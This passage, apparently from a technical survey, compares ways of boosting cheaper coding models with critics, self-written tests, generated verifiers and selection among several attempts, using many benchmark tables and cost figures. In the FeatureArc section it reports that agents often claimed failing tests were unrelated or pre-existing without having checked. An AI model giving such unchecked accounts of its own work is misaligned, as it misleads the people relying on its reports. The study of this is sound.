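V4-Pro benefits from checking too. With the critic that gave V4-Flash its best Terminal-Bench result, V4-Pro gained 14.3 points, so its lead grew by about 7 points. Averaged over all 17 designs, checking widened the gap on Terminal-Bench, where V4-Pro gained 6.8 points and V4-Flash 1.1. It narrowed the gap slightly on SWE-bench Verified, where V4-Pro gained 1.2 points and V4-Flash 2.6.

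### Which models gained most

The other five models show no simple link between price and gain. The table gives each model's average gain from the four critic designs and its largest gain from any of the 17 designs, in percentage points.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Critic average, Terminal-Bench | Critic average, SWE-bench Verified | Largest gain, Terminal-Bench | Largest gain, SWE-bench Verified |
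|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | $5.37 | +14.9 | +1.1 | +19.0 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $5.37 | +10.3 | +4.0 | +13.3 | +5.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.18 | +4.5 | +2.0 | +9.5 | +13.8 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | $4.03 | +4.2 | +17.0 | +8.3 | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $3.58 | +9.2 | +4.6 | +17.9 | +6.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $1.25 | +7.9 | +9.2 | +11.9 | +14.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.30 | +3.0 | 0.0 | +7.1 | +10.3 |

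Qwen3.7-Max gained most from critics on Terminal-Bench, although it is tied for the highest price. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi, which is fairly expensive, and MiniMax, which is cheap, gained most. V4-Flash, the cheapest of the seven models, gained least on both benchmarks. Perhaps it could not act on the critics' findings, since turning a correct diagnosis into a working fix takes some skill.

Expensive models did not always start with high scores. Qwen3.7-Max reached 59.5% on Terminal-Bench with a design that added 10.7 points, so it started at about 49%, below the average for the seven models. By the same calculation, Kimi started at about 52%, yet critics helped it much less on that benchmark. Room to improve therefore explains only part of the difference in gains.

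Individual results in this table are noisy. The Terminal-Bench gains mostly come in steps of 1.2 points, or one run in 84, so V4-Flash's best result is six runs, or about 7 points, above its baseline. If the 84 runs on each side were independent, the margin of error on one model's gain would be about 15 points either way. Using the same tasks on both sides reduces that, but probably not enough to make a 7-point gain reliable. The averages over seven models are less noisy, but the differences among the four critic designs could easily be chance.

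Picking the best of 17 designs after seeing the results inflates the gain further. If none of the designs had any effect on a model that passes 55% of its runs, and all the runs were independent, the best of the 17 would still appear to gain nearly 10 points on average. With the correlation between repeated runs that *Continue or Restart?* measured on repository issues, that figure falls to about 5. V4-Flash's gain of 7.1 points lies between the two, so luck could account for all of it.

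To avoid this, a team can choose a design on one set of tasks and measure it on another. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this separately for each model in *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*. They adjust the harness using tasks that the model passes only some of the time, then freeze it and test it on other benchmarks.

The choice of tasks also affects the size of the gains. Zhang and colleagues used a trial with four of the seven models to pick a balance of Terminal-Bench tasks that the models usually solved, sometimes solved and usually failed. They adjusted the SWE-bench set after seeing baseline results. If the runs that guided the choice also served as the baseline, scores would tend to rise on a rerun for tasks picked because models failed them, and fall for tasks picked because models solved them, even with nothing changed. Repeating the baseline runs on the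 chosen tasks would show how far the two effects cancel.

The selected tasks leave more room for improvement than the full benchmark. The seven models averaged 55.1% on them, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at 81.0% and Qwen3.8-Max at 86.6% on all of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The harness and settings may differ, but a model that already passes 87% has only 13 points left to gain, so a critic can't keep adding 10.

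The model version also matters. Zhang and colleagues identify their cheap model only as V4-Flash, which DeepSeek has since updated. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the updated version solved 82.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly more than GLM-5.2. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, V4.1-Flash passed 74.2% of tasks and V4-Flash passed 54.4%. That 20-point gain is about twice the largest gain that any checking design gave V4-Flash on either of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks.

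## Where the tests come from and how far they can be trusted

Jain's agents could check their work against ready-made specifications, but most agents have only a short bug report, the repository's existing tests and whatever tests they write themselves.

### How much it helps when agents write tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,000 published runs in which six models each attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The models ran in mini-SWE-agent, whose prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves the rest to the model. The team counted the tasks on which an agent created at least one new Python file with a test-style name.

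| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

Of these six models, the three lowest-scoring wrote test files most often. This doesn't support one argument for a self-testing harness, that weaker models skip checks that stronger ones make unprompted. The results also don't show that writing tests does harm, since each model wrote test files about as often on the tasks it solved as on those it failed. Agents ran their new tests more often on failed tasks (6.5 times on average, against 4.8), probably because they spent longer on hard problems.

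Many of these files were not strictly tests. An assertion raises an error if a condition is false, so it gives a clear pass or fail. A print statement only displays a value for the agent to interpret, so a harness that waits for tests to pass cannot use it as a signal. On the tasks it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and 5 assertions per task, and the other models also wrote far more print statements than assertions.

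The team then did another 2,000 runs with four of the models, using changed prompts. It asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and Kimi and DeepSeek to write none. The third column of the table shows the share of tasks on which the agent started or stopped writing test files as asked.

| Model | Request | Changed as asked | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens |
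|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write none | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write none | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant, but the token savings are large. Kimi used about 1.05 million input tokens per solved task by default and 0.56 million when prompted not to write test files.

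This is weaker evidence against testing than it looks. The prompts targeted new test files, but agents could still run the repository's existing tests or type a quick check into the shell. GPT-5.2 may have tested its work that way all along, since the count misses such checks. Each model also attempted each task only once per prompt, and some of the published runs used an older version of the harness or a different route to the model. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it newly solved 27 tasks and newly failed 27 others. The intervals are also wide enough that Kimi and DeepSeek could each be more than 5 points worse without test files, so neither has been shown to do equally well within a 5-point margin.

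### What a passing self-test is worth

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents' own tests agree with hidden ones. Ten coding agents built 73 software features in 263 stages, without learning whether earlier stages had passed. The agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

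These figures imply that the agents' final tests accepted about 77% of correct work and 70% of wrong work, a ratio of 1.1. In the earlier retry calculation, a model that succeeds 30% of the time needed a ratio of at least 9.3 to reach 80%. The tests were no more useful with a better model. Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent in the comparison, passed 68.6% of the stages where its own final tests passed and 68.4% of stages overall.

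The comparison uses only the last test result of each stage. An agent may already have fixed bugs that its tests caught earlier, so testing could have been useful even though the final pass carried little information.

The agents' tests exercised every acceptance criterion in 68.4% of stages, and those stages passed the hidden tests more often than stages whose tests covered only some criteria (54.9% against 42.1%). But a test can cover a requirement and expect the wrong answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues found 239 stages that failed the hidden tests even though they started from sound code, had tests for every criterion and ended with those tests passing. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures, and a missed case or an unfinished part caused 24.3%.

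Unfair hidden tests don't explain this, because the agents had the information they needed and misapplied it. In a sample of 60 such stages, the specifications stated the first expectation that the agent's code failed outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the existing code.

Agents also tended to dismiss failures. They ended 367 stages with a failing test, and in 321 of them they said the failure was unrelated to their changes or existed before them. They had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some dismissals may have been right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests. A harness could check this by running the failing test on the starting code.

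Larger programs can pass all their tests and still have major gaps. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents rewrote established software tools without access to the originals. Their version of Make, a tool that builds software from source code, passed all the tests they wrote for it, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Fixing the problems that real builds exposed took about another week.

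### Why code and its tests fail together

Suppose the agent in the bill-splitting example interprets the task to mean that the first person pays the whole remainder. For a bill of $10.01, its code returns `[335, 333, 333]` and its test expects the same result, so the test passes even though the code is wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which two things made from the same interpretation fail on the same inputs. This can happen even when the agent isn't gaming its tests.

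Tests can be less reliable when a model writes them after the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) points out that any faulty code the model has already written becomes part of the context for its tests. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that models write less accurate assertions when the prompt includes misleading code.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a harness that writes and revises both tests and code. In most of its failures, the final code passed the agent's own tests but failed the repository's held-out tests. In fewer than 10%, the agent rewrote correct code to satisfy a bad test or dropped a good test to suit bad code. In a 2025 study by Chen, Tao and colleagues, wrong tests often led models repairing short functions to damage correct programs. On repository work, at least in the TDD-Agent harness, the bigger problem seems to be incorrect code that passes the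 agent's own tests.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* argues that having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't adopt the builder's interpretation of the task by reading its code, tests or explanations. Even then, two copies of one model may misread a task in the same way because they share their training.

Evidence from outside coding shows that a model can repeat the same mistakes even when it starts fresh. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt professional tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each, in separate runs. Of the values on which all ten attempts agreed, 34% were wrong. Code may be better protected because running it can contradict a wrong belief, but only if someone writes a test that checks that belief.

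Having a model read the code is no substitute for testing it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models whether finished implementations were correct, without telling them who had written the code. The models were right 53% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The form of a test also reveals little about its quality. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared human and agent-written tests in more than 200,000 files from open-source projects and found about the same split between strong and weak assertions in both. But the agents' tests were more often flaky (their results could change when the code had not), mainly because of careless file handling and uncontrolled random numbers. In a self-testing loop, a flaky test can cause a false alarm.

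### What an outside signal adds

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how agents perform when the verdict on their code comes from outside the agent. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code the agent left after the previous one. Without this feedback, ten models completed 51% of the chains on average. When the agent received a message after each failed request saying that verification had failed, and got one round of repair, the average rose to 59%. Individual models gained between 1 and 22 points.

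With the bare message, agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their failed requests. Naming the failing test raised that to between a quarter and a half. These verdicts came from the hidden tests, so they were more reliable than those most harnesses could provide. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke a previously passing test, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

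Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, compared how much different kinds of outside information help coding agents. They extracted five signals from the correct solutions and tests of 1,243 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and two newer, harder benchmarks, SWE-bench Live and SWE-bench Pro, then gave them to agents one at a time. Without any signals, the agents fixed 23.2% of bugs and built 13.3% of new features. The table gives the gain from each signal in percentage points.

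| Signal | What the agent received | Bug fixes | New features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction test | Tests that fail until the issue is resolved, and the command to run them | +44.1 | +46.2 |
| Execution context | The chain of function calls around the fault | +16.6 | +9.3 |
| API usage | The functions that the correct solution calls, with their definitions | +14.5 | +7.9 |
| Edit location | The places that the correct solution changes | +13.9 | +8.3 |
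| Regression test | The existing tests that must still pass, and the command to run them | +6.0 | +2.3 |

The reproduction tests were the benchmarks' own hidden fail-to-pass tests, so the gain from them is the most that any test-writing step could achieve. Regression tests, which repositories usually already have, helped least. With all five signals, each model solved at least 97% of tasks on every benchmark the team tried it on.

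The reproduction test helped mainly by making the request precise. When Li and colleagues replaced the test code with a plain-language description of the required behaviour, the gain shrank by only 4%. If Jain's task was similar, a precise description of what the service should do may have helped Luna more than the ability to test it.

### A stronger model writing tests for a weaker one

Hidden tests aren't available in real work, so Li and colleagues also had a stronger model work out each signal from the issue and the code. The stronger model had 50 steps, and a weaker model then had 70 steps to solve the task using the result. The baseline was the weaker model alone with 120 steps. Each column below shows the gain over that baseline, in points, on a sample of 100 tasks.

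| Signal | GPT-5 for GPT-4o, SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 for GPT-5, SWE-bench Live | Sonnet 4.6 for GPT-5, SWE-bench Pro (Python) | Sonnet 4.6 for GPT-5, SWE-bench Pro (Go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction test | +26 | +24 | +28 | +19 |
| Execution context | +14 | +14 | +9 | +10 |
| API usage | +8 | +14 | +11 | +12 |
| Edit location | +12 | +8 | +6 | +6 |
| Regression test | +4 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

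When the weaker model did both stages itself, it gained at most 4 points. Writing a test first therefore helped little on its own, and most of the benefit came from the stronger model's better understanding of the task. Its tests could help without being perfect. Only 20.5% of agent-written reproduction tests fully captured the issue, and 55.5% missed some cases. The rest failed to reproduce it or came from agents that could not work out how to run the repository.

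When the stronger model wrote the reproduction tests, the pair beat the stronger model working alone. This probably applies to the pairs with Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o solved 39.4% of SWE-bench Verified with the true execution context and less without it, so a 26-point gain would bring it to at most 65.4%, below the 70% or more that GPT-5 solves.

The GPT-4o pair also makes no economic sense. Writing the test with GPT-5 cost $0.39 per task, and running GPT-4o, the weaker model, with that test cost another $1.74. GPT-5 could attempt the whole task for about $0.35. The pair on SWE-bench Live looks better. The test from Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.78 and GPT-5's work cost $0.47, for a total of $1.25. GPT-5 alone cost about $1.11 and solved 24 fewer tasks in every 100. A buyer would still have to compare the pair's cost with that of Sonnet 4.6 doing the whole job.

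### Tests that a cheaper model derives from the issue

A cheaper model can also try to clarify the task for itself. In Kuang, Tao and colleagues' *REAgent* (2026), an agent explores the code and expands the bug report into structured requirements, including steps to reproduce the bug and criteria for success. The harness then generates a patch and ten test scripts from those requirements. If the patch fails any script, another agent looks for conflicts, omissions or ambiguities in the requirements, and the process repeats for up to four rounds.

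The team tried this with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. The table compares the results with those of Trae-agent, an industrial coding agent and the strongest of the five alternatives overall. A test script counts as correct if it reproduces the bug, passes once the human fix is applied and contains no failing regression test.

| Benchmark | Model | Solved, Trae-agent | Solved, REAgent | Correct test scripts, written directly | Correct test scripts, REAgent after four rounds |
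|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28% | 37% | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Qwen-Plus | 17% | 24% | 15.1% | 56.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35% | 46% | 12.9% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen-Plus | 24% | 32% | 13.3% | 47.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% | 21% | 10.6% | 30.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Qwen-Plus | 5% | 15% | 10.4% | 44.0% |

When a model wrote tests directly from the issue, about one script in eight was correct. Four rounds of refinement more than doubled that share in every setting, but most scripts were still wrong in all settings except one. The harness could use such poor tests because it had ten of them and scored each patch by the share it passed. If no patch passed all ten, the harness built its final patch from the highest-scoring requirements.

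Replacing parts of the harness showed that gathering information was at least as important as testing. Replacing the test runs with a model's opinion of the requirements lowered the share of tasks solved by 7.7 points on average. Replacing the agent's exploration of the code with a simple keyword search lowered it by 9.5 points.

Part of REAgent's gain over Trae-agent also comes from extra rounds. With a single round, REAgent on DeepSeek solved 25.7% of tasks across the three benchmarks, hardly more than Trae-agent's 24.7%. With four rounds it solved 34.7%. Kuang and colleagues ran Trae-agent with its own feature for using extra computation switched off, so the two did not have equal budgets. On the tasks it solved, REAgent with DeepSeek cost an average of $1.47, against $1.05 for Trae-agent. These averages exclude spending on failed tasks, so they aren't costs per accepted result.

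### Measuring the reliability of generated verifiers

A verifier is a program that decides whether an attempt at a task succeeded. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write verifiers from only the task and its starting files, before any attempt existed, so that the verifiers could not copy a builder's mistakes. The team then ran the verifiers on attempts of known quality, such as the correct solution, an empty attempt and a damaged copy of the correct solution, and compared the verdicts with those of the benchmark's own tests.

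The simplest measure would be the share of verdicts that match, but this can flatter a useless verifier. If 80 of 100 attempts are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is right 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts that match, and p_e is the share that would match by chance, given how often the verifier and the benchmark each accept. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a verifier accepts 10 of the 20 correct attempts and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. It matches the benchmark on 82% of attempts, and chance alone would give 69.2%, so κ is 0.42. *Veritas* reports a stricter version, κ*, which counts a missing verdict as a mistake because a loop can't use a verifier that crashes.

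GLM-5.2 wrote all the verifiers in this table. Seven general-purpose harnesses, including Codex CLI and Claude Code, received only a description of what to produce. Veritas adds a list of the evidence the verifier will be able to see and a set of rules for writing the verifier, such as checking results rather than implementation details. On some tasks it also supplies a library of domain rules.

| Benchmark | Tasks | κ*, seven general-purpose harnesses | κ*, Veritas |
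|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 58 | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (research tasks) | 39 | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |

The two terminal benchmarks are a fairer test than the other two because the team used tasks from those other two to design Veritas. The ranges show how much the harness matters when the model stays the same. Some of the low scores come from verifiers that were never delivered or failed to run, which happened often on Terminal-Bench.

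A stronger model did not reliably write better verifiers. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.28 in Veritas and 0.31 in Codex CLI. Qwen3.7-Plus, the cheap model used as the critic in the checking experiments, scored 0.68 in Veritas and 0.51 in its maker's own harness. Sol did better on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 0.69 in Veritas and 0.72 in Codex CLI, against 0.55 and 0.54 for Qwen. Each set-up ran once, and repeated runs on τ²-bench differed by as much as 0.08, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

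The generated verifiers were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, those that Veritas produced with GLM-5.2 rejected 97% of empty attempts and 89% of damaged solutions, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Some required an exact answer that the task did not specify and rejected everything else. Builders' own tests tend to be too lenient, so writing the verifier separately seems to replace many false passes with false rejections.

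The verifier accepts correct work about four times as often as wrong work (45% against 11%), compared with 1.1 times for the self-tests in *FeatureArc*. This is a limited improvement for a retry loop. If every task were equally hard, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would be right on 64% of tasks with unlimited retries but on 44% with five, because the verifier would reject so many correct attempts. The ratio may be lower in practice, because real mistakes are probably harder to detect than a deliberately damaged solution.

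## Making several attempts and selecting one

A harness can also run the cheaper model several times on the same task, each time in a fresh copy of the code, and submit only the patch that looks best. It can choose by running tests on every patch, or by having a model compare patches in pairs or score each one. An over-strict verifier does less harm here than in a retry loop because it only has to rank correct patches above wrong ones. In a retry loop, it keeps rejecting correct work until the attempts run out.

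*S\** (2025) describes a method for short programs that writes several candidates in parallel, repairs each one using test results, and then generates new inputs to help choose among them. With this method, a 14-billion-parameter model outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini, which did not use it.

### Eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano

Sunkaraneni and colleagues, whose theorems treat coverage and selection separately, measured both on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, in a system with four steps:

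1. The model attempts the task eight times in mini-SWE-agent, which produces eight patches.
2. Critics read the issue and one patch at a time and judge whether the patch fixes the issue without breaking anything else. Each patch gets five such judgements, and the harness drops it if all five are negative.
3. A comparator reads the issue and two of the remaining patches. It writes down what it thinks is wrong, lists what each patch changes, and picks a winner or declares a tie. It sees each pair in both orders, and a patch wins only if the comparator prefers it both times.
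4. The harness submits the patch that wins the most pairings.

No selection step runs code. The critics and the comparator see only the first 2,000 characters of the issue and the first 8,000 of each patch. *Weak-Model Critic-Comparator*, a summary of the work on DAIR.AI's site, wrongly describes the candidates as run and verified. The experiment is therefore evidence about choosing patches by reading them, although the agents could run tests during their attempts.

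A single run solved 67.0% of tasks. At least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 79.0% of tasks, and the selector solved 76.4%. The selector therefore gained 9.4 of the 12 available points, or 78.3%. The 67.0% comes from a separate run, however, and measured from the eight attempts' average of 68.4%, the selector achieved about 75% of the possible gain. Simple rules did much worse on the same patches. Choosing the shortest patch solved 69.4% of tasks, and choosing the one most similar to the others solved 70.0%.

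Of the 118 tasks that the system failed, 105 had no correct patch among the eight, so a better selector could have solved only 13 more. More attempts would have helped little, since 16 attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one correct patch only to 79.2%. If all tasks were equally hard, eight attempts with a 68.4% success rate each would have produced a correct patch for more than 99.9% of them.

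Sunkaraneni and colleagues then ran a simpler selector, with the comparator but no critics, on eight patches per task from each of four models.

| Model | Average attempt | Comparator's choice | Coverage of eight attempts | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
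| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

Coverage is nearly the same for all four models, so most of the difference between their final scores comes from selection. For Gemma, the comparator did worse than choosing the shortest patch, which solved 62.8%.

A selector can do better with more information about the code. In another test on Qwen3.6-27B's patches, Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave the comparator access to the repository. When it picked a winner between a correct and an incorrect patch, its accuracy rose from 56% to 63%. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, and the reported recovery rose from 24% to 40%. Those recovery figures imply that an average attempt solves about 63% of tasks, but the paper elsewhere gives 66.4% for this model, which would make recovery about 5% and 25%. The gain of 2.6 points, or 13 tasks, is the same with either baseline. Repository access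 also made each judgement considerably slower.

### What the match with Claude Opus 4.5 cost

Sunkaraneni and colleagues compare their 76.4% with a published result for Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, which also scored 76.4% at $1.05 per task. According to the DAIR.AI summary, the system also matched Gemini 3 Pro. The table adds the cost per accepted result to the paper's figures.

| Set-up | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Cost per accepted result |
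|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, one attempt | $0.11 | 68.4% | $0.16 |
| Eight attempts, one comparator vote per pair | $0.97 | 75.5% | $1.28 |
| Eight attempts, three votes per pair | $1.10 | 76.2% | $1.45 |
| Eight attempts, five critics and three votes per pair | $1.25 | 76.4% | $1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, one attempt | $1.05 | 76.4% | $1.37 |

The version of the small model that reached 76.4% matched Opus but cost 19% more per task. A version with one vote per pair cost 8% less than Opus and solved about one fewer task per hundred. The two sets of costs come from different providers and settings, so differences this small mean little. The DAIR.AI summary describes choosing among eight attempts by the small model as cheaper than one call to a frontier model, but that holds only for the version with one vote per pair.

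The eight attempts cost $0.90, and one round of comparisons added $0.07. Using fifteen votes per pair raised the total to $1.85 but led to slightly fewer solved tasks than using three.

The cheapest setup in the table, a single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, may be the most useful to a buyer. It solved about 90% as many tasks as Opus for about a tenth of the price. Upgrading to the full system costs about $14 for each additional task solved, so it makes sense only if a failed task costs the buyer more than that.

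The two models' true success rates may also differ, even though their scores are identical. A score of 76.4% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of almost 4 points, and if the two scores were independent, the true difference could be about 5 points either way. Using the same tasks for both models narrows that range, but by an unknown amount.

### Choosing with tests, checklists and scores

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of choosing among the same patches in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. They ran two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family 16 times on each SWE-bench Verified task. For three of the methods, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository in advance and wrote tests, a patch of its own, or a rubric, which is a weighted checklist of what a good fix should do. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

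| How the harness chooses | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests by Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch by Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A model's score for each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| A rubric by Sonnet 4.5 | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| A perfect selector | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Each rubric item is specific enough for a model to mark as met or not met, such as whether the patch adds a certain method to a certain class. GPT-5 marked the items, and the harness submitted the patch with the highest weighted score. Writing a rubric and grading 16 patches against it cost $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 for writing and running tests.

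The tests probably did worse because a test has to both run in an unfamiliar repository and expect the right behaviour. The experiments on generated tests showed that model-written tests often fail to do one or the other. A harness that combined tests with rubrics did better than one that used either alone.

Rubric quality depended on which model wrote the rubric. When used to choose among Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro led to scores of about 54%, while rubrics by open coding models, including Qwen3-Coder itself, led to about 45%. A cheap model choosing among its own attempts therefore gained about 5 points over a random pick, and a stronger model's rubric added roughly 9 more. The model that graded patches against the rubric mattered less, as GPT-5-mini reached 52.6% and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort 55.0%.

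This is a good way to use a stronger model sparingly, but it did not let Qwen3-Coder match Opus 4.5. Qwen3-Coder reached 54% on these tasks with 16 attempts and an Opus rubric, while Opus 4.5 solves more than 70% in a single attempt.

Choosing by tests works better when good tests come with the task. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had each of five low-cost models write three programs per problem for 100 competition problems, which came with example inputs and answers. Choosing the program that passed the most examples solved 453 of the 500 combinations of model and problem. Having the same model read its three programs and choose one solved 376. The harness submitted nothing when the model failed to name a usable choice, and submitting the first program in those cases would have recovered 61 of the lost solutions. Running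 the examples would still have solved more, and it cost 12% to 49% less than having the model choose.

### Small differences between good attempts

Judges often cannot separate two plausible attempts. A model scoring attempts from 1 to 5 may give both a 5 even though one is wrong. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that scores tied in 27% of comparisons between attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. To break the ties, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If the judge puts 60% on a score of 15 and 40% on 16, the attempt gets 15.4.

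In one example, two agents each rewrote a slow database query. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with that of the new version. The other tested its version only on a small database of its own, and its version was wrong. Over 100 evaluations, a judge giving whole-number scores from 1 to 5 scored the two attempts equally 88 times. With the averaged scores on a 20-point scale, the correct attempt scored higher 77 times and lower 23 times.

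Repeating the judgement helped only slightly. A single evaluation ranked a correct attempt above a wrong one 74.7% of the time, and the average of 16 evaluations did so 77.5% of the time. If the errors had been independent, a majority of 15 votes would have been right about 98% of the time, so the judge evidently makes the same mistakes repeatedly.

Kwok and colleagues also tried mixing models. For each SWE-bench Verified task, they took one patch each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, which score 76.8%, 75.8% and 75.8% alone. At least one of the three patches was correct on 84.4% of tasks, a higher share than with eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano, probably because different models fail on different tasks. When the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash selected one patch per task, the score was 78.2%. That is seven more tasks than Opus solved alone, a gain that could easily be chance,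 and it requires paying for the Opus attempt as well as the others. A perfect selector would have solved 31 more tasks, so there is still room to improve the selection.

### Choosing each step instead of each patch

Sampling whole attempts is slow and wasteful because the harness discards all but one. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) selected individual actions instead. At every step, the model proposes several next actions, an evaluator scores them against a checklist for the issue, and the harness executes only the highest-scoring one. They had already trained the evaluator to rank complete attempts and used its scores to train the two Qwen3 models that they tested on SWE-bench Verified.

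| Model | Method | Tasks solved | Minutes per task | Commands run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | one attempt | 38.9% | 18.7 | 67 |
| 4 billion parameters | parallel attempts | 40.2% | 54.1 | 376 |
| 4 billion parameters | guided steps | 40.7% | 31.6 | 119 |
| 30 billion parameters | one attempt | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| 30 billion parameters | parallel attempts | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
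| 30 billion parameters | guided steps | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

Guidance added 7.7 points for the larger model, but ordinary parallel attempts accounted for 6.4 of them. The remaining 1.3 points are too few to show that guidance improves selection. Guidance was clearly faster, taking 57% as long and running a third as many commands. The result is still below the 74.2% that Han and colleagues list for a single attempt by Gemini 3 Pro.

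The smaller model gained only 1.8 points, even though it had far more failed tasks to fix, probably because many of those tasks were blind spots for it.

### Giving the stronger model more attempts

In most of these comparisons, the stronger model gets one attempt. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* that giving it several attempts raises its score too. Their harness runs a model 16 times on a task, and the model writes a short summary of each run. The harness then compares the summaries in a tournament of pairs, with eight votes per pair, until four remain. It starts 16 new runs with those four summaries in the prompt and holds a second tournament to choose the final answer. No step uses the hidden tests.

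Summaries worked better than full logs, which were too long and noisy to compare. Choosing between two at a time worked better than choosing among larger groups. The second round, which used what earlier runs had learned, sometimes solved tasks that all 16 of the original independent runs had failed, as Opus 4.5 did on the Terminal-Bench task gpt2-codegolf.

The table sets Kim and colleagues' results beside other models that had extra attempts.

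| Model | Benchmark | Attempts | Pass rate, one attempt | Pass rate after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 68.4% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 32 | 72.3% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 32 | 70.9% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 32 | 52.5% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 32 | 46.9% | 59.1% |
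| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% |

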